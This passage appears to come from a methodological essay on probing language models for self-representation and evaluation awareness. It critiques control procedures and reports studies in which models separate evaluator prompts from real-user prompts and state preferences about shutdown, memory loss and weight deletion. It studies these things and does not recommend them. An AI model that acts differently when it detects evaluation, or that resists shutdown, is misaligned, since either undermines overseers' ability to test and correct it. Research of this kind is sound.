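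Self-representation studies can use the same control whenever they build a direction from pairs. The control should repeat every step of the real procedure, including the choice of layer. If flipped directions separate "What are you?" from "What is photosynthesis?" nearly as well as the real direction does, the two prompts differ in too many ways for the score to mean much.

Comparing the real direction with a content-free one, like shuffling the labels, won't reveal a consistent pronoun confound. Random signs mostly cancel the pronoun's effect in the content-free direction, while the real direction keeps all of it and would easily outperform the control for that reason.

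### Sixteen matched pairs

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* combined its 16 matched pairs of prompts into one direction. In the sample pair, one prompt begins "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In all six models, the direction separated honesty tests from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The researchers consider surface features an unlikely explanation because the pairs match in style, length and topic.

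Sixteen pairs are plenty for a sign-flip test, because their signs can be combined in 65,536 ways. It is harder to tell whether another researcher's 16 pairs would give the same direction. Reporting the direction and score for each pair, or for separate groups of wordings, would help show whether they would.

Matching the pairs also doesn't control for differences among the prompts that the direction later scores. The researchers acknowledge that the honesty tests and user messages differ in topic, style and length. When they averaged over tokens in Nemotron3-49B, the direction's middle-layer scores separated the two sets the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on mathematics and trivia questions did not carry over to the honesty tests. This would be expected if the score partly reflected features of particular benchmarks.

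The researchers used random directions as a control, and these averaged an AUROC near 0.5. This control is weaker than Noël's. Random directions with AUROCs of 0.35 and 0.65 also average 0.5, although each separates the prompts to some extent. Flipping the signs of the 16 pairs and taking the best layer each time would be a fairer comparison.

The study's claim that all six models represent some difference between the two sets needs less evidence than a ranking of the models would. But the researchers also report that the separation grew during fine-tuning. This is a comparison between models, so it would be more convincing if it held across several independently written sets of pairs.

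Some directions depend less on wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions built with differently worded instructions had high cosines with one another, but mostly low cosines with directions built without an instruction. Self-representation directions could also stay similar across wordings, or they could change with them.

### What carries over to self-representation

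The limits on separability, intervals and p-values apply to any probe. The number of framings does not apply in the same way to probes of self-representation, because Noël measured it for evaluation awareness. The closest evidence about the self comes from what models write. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory. The main analysis covered only five of the models because of missing answers.

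87.6% of the variance specific to each model's preferences depended on the format. Simulated data with no format effect gave an average of 27.8%, so the method's bias can't explain the result. A single format used once had a coefficient of 0.051, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats with five repeats each. But the coefficient across the five formats varied widely by question. It was 0.894 for preferences about human oversight and zero for those about weight deletion.

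Very similar formats can hide this problem. Models ranked outcomes almost identically when asked to choose between them and when asked to predict that choice (r = 0.99), but their choices had a correlation of −0.29 with their answers on a verbal intensity scale. If Hung had used only the first two formats, the preferences would have looked far more stable. Kishore (2026) gives the same warning about near-identical paraphrases in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory.

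It is an open question whether probes for self-representation vary as much. The anchor prompts that name, question or deny an identity would be a good place to start, because they differ in more than wording. A researcher could write ten families of prompts about the model, pair each with controls that contain "you" and AI vocabulary, and build a separate direction from each family in several models. The cosines between directions would show whether the families identify the same thing, and the researcher could use the formula for Eρ² to calculate how many families are needed to compare models.

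A high coefficient would still not show what the directions represent. In Kishore's simulated example, language models rated learners' writing very consistently across prompts, but they rewarded length more than human raters did. The consistency statistics counted that bias as part of the signal. In the same way, if all ten families contain "you" and their controls don't, the pronoun will make the directions agree. Dadfar's larger prompt set halved d but had the same limitation, because it kept the differences in wording between the two groups.
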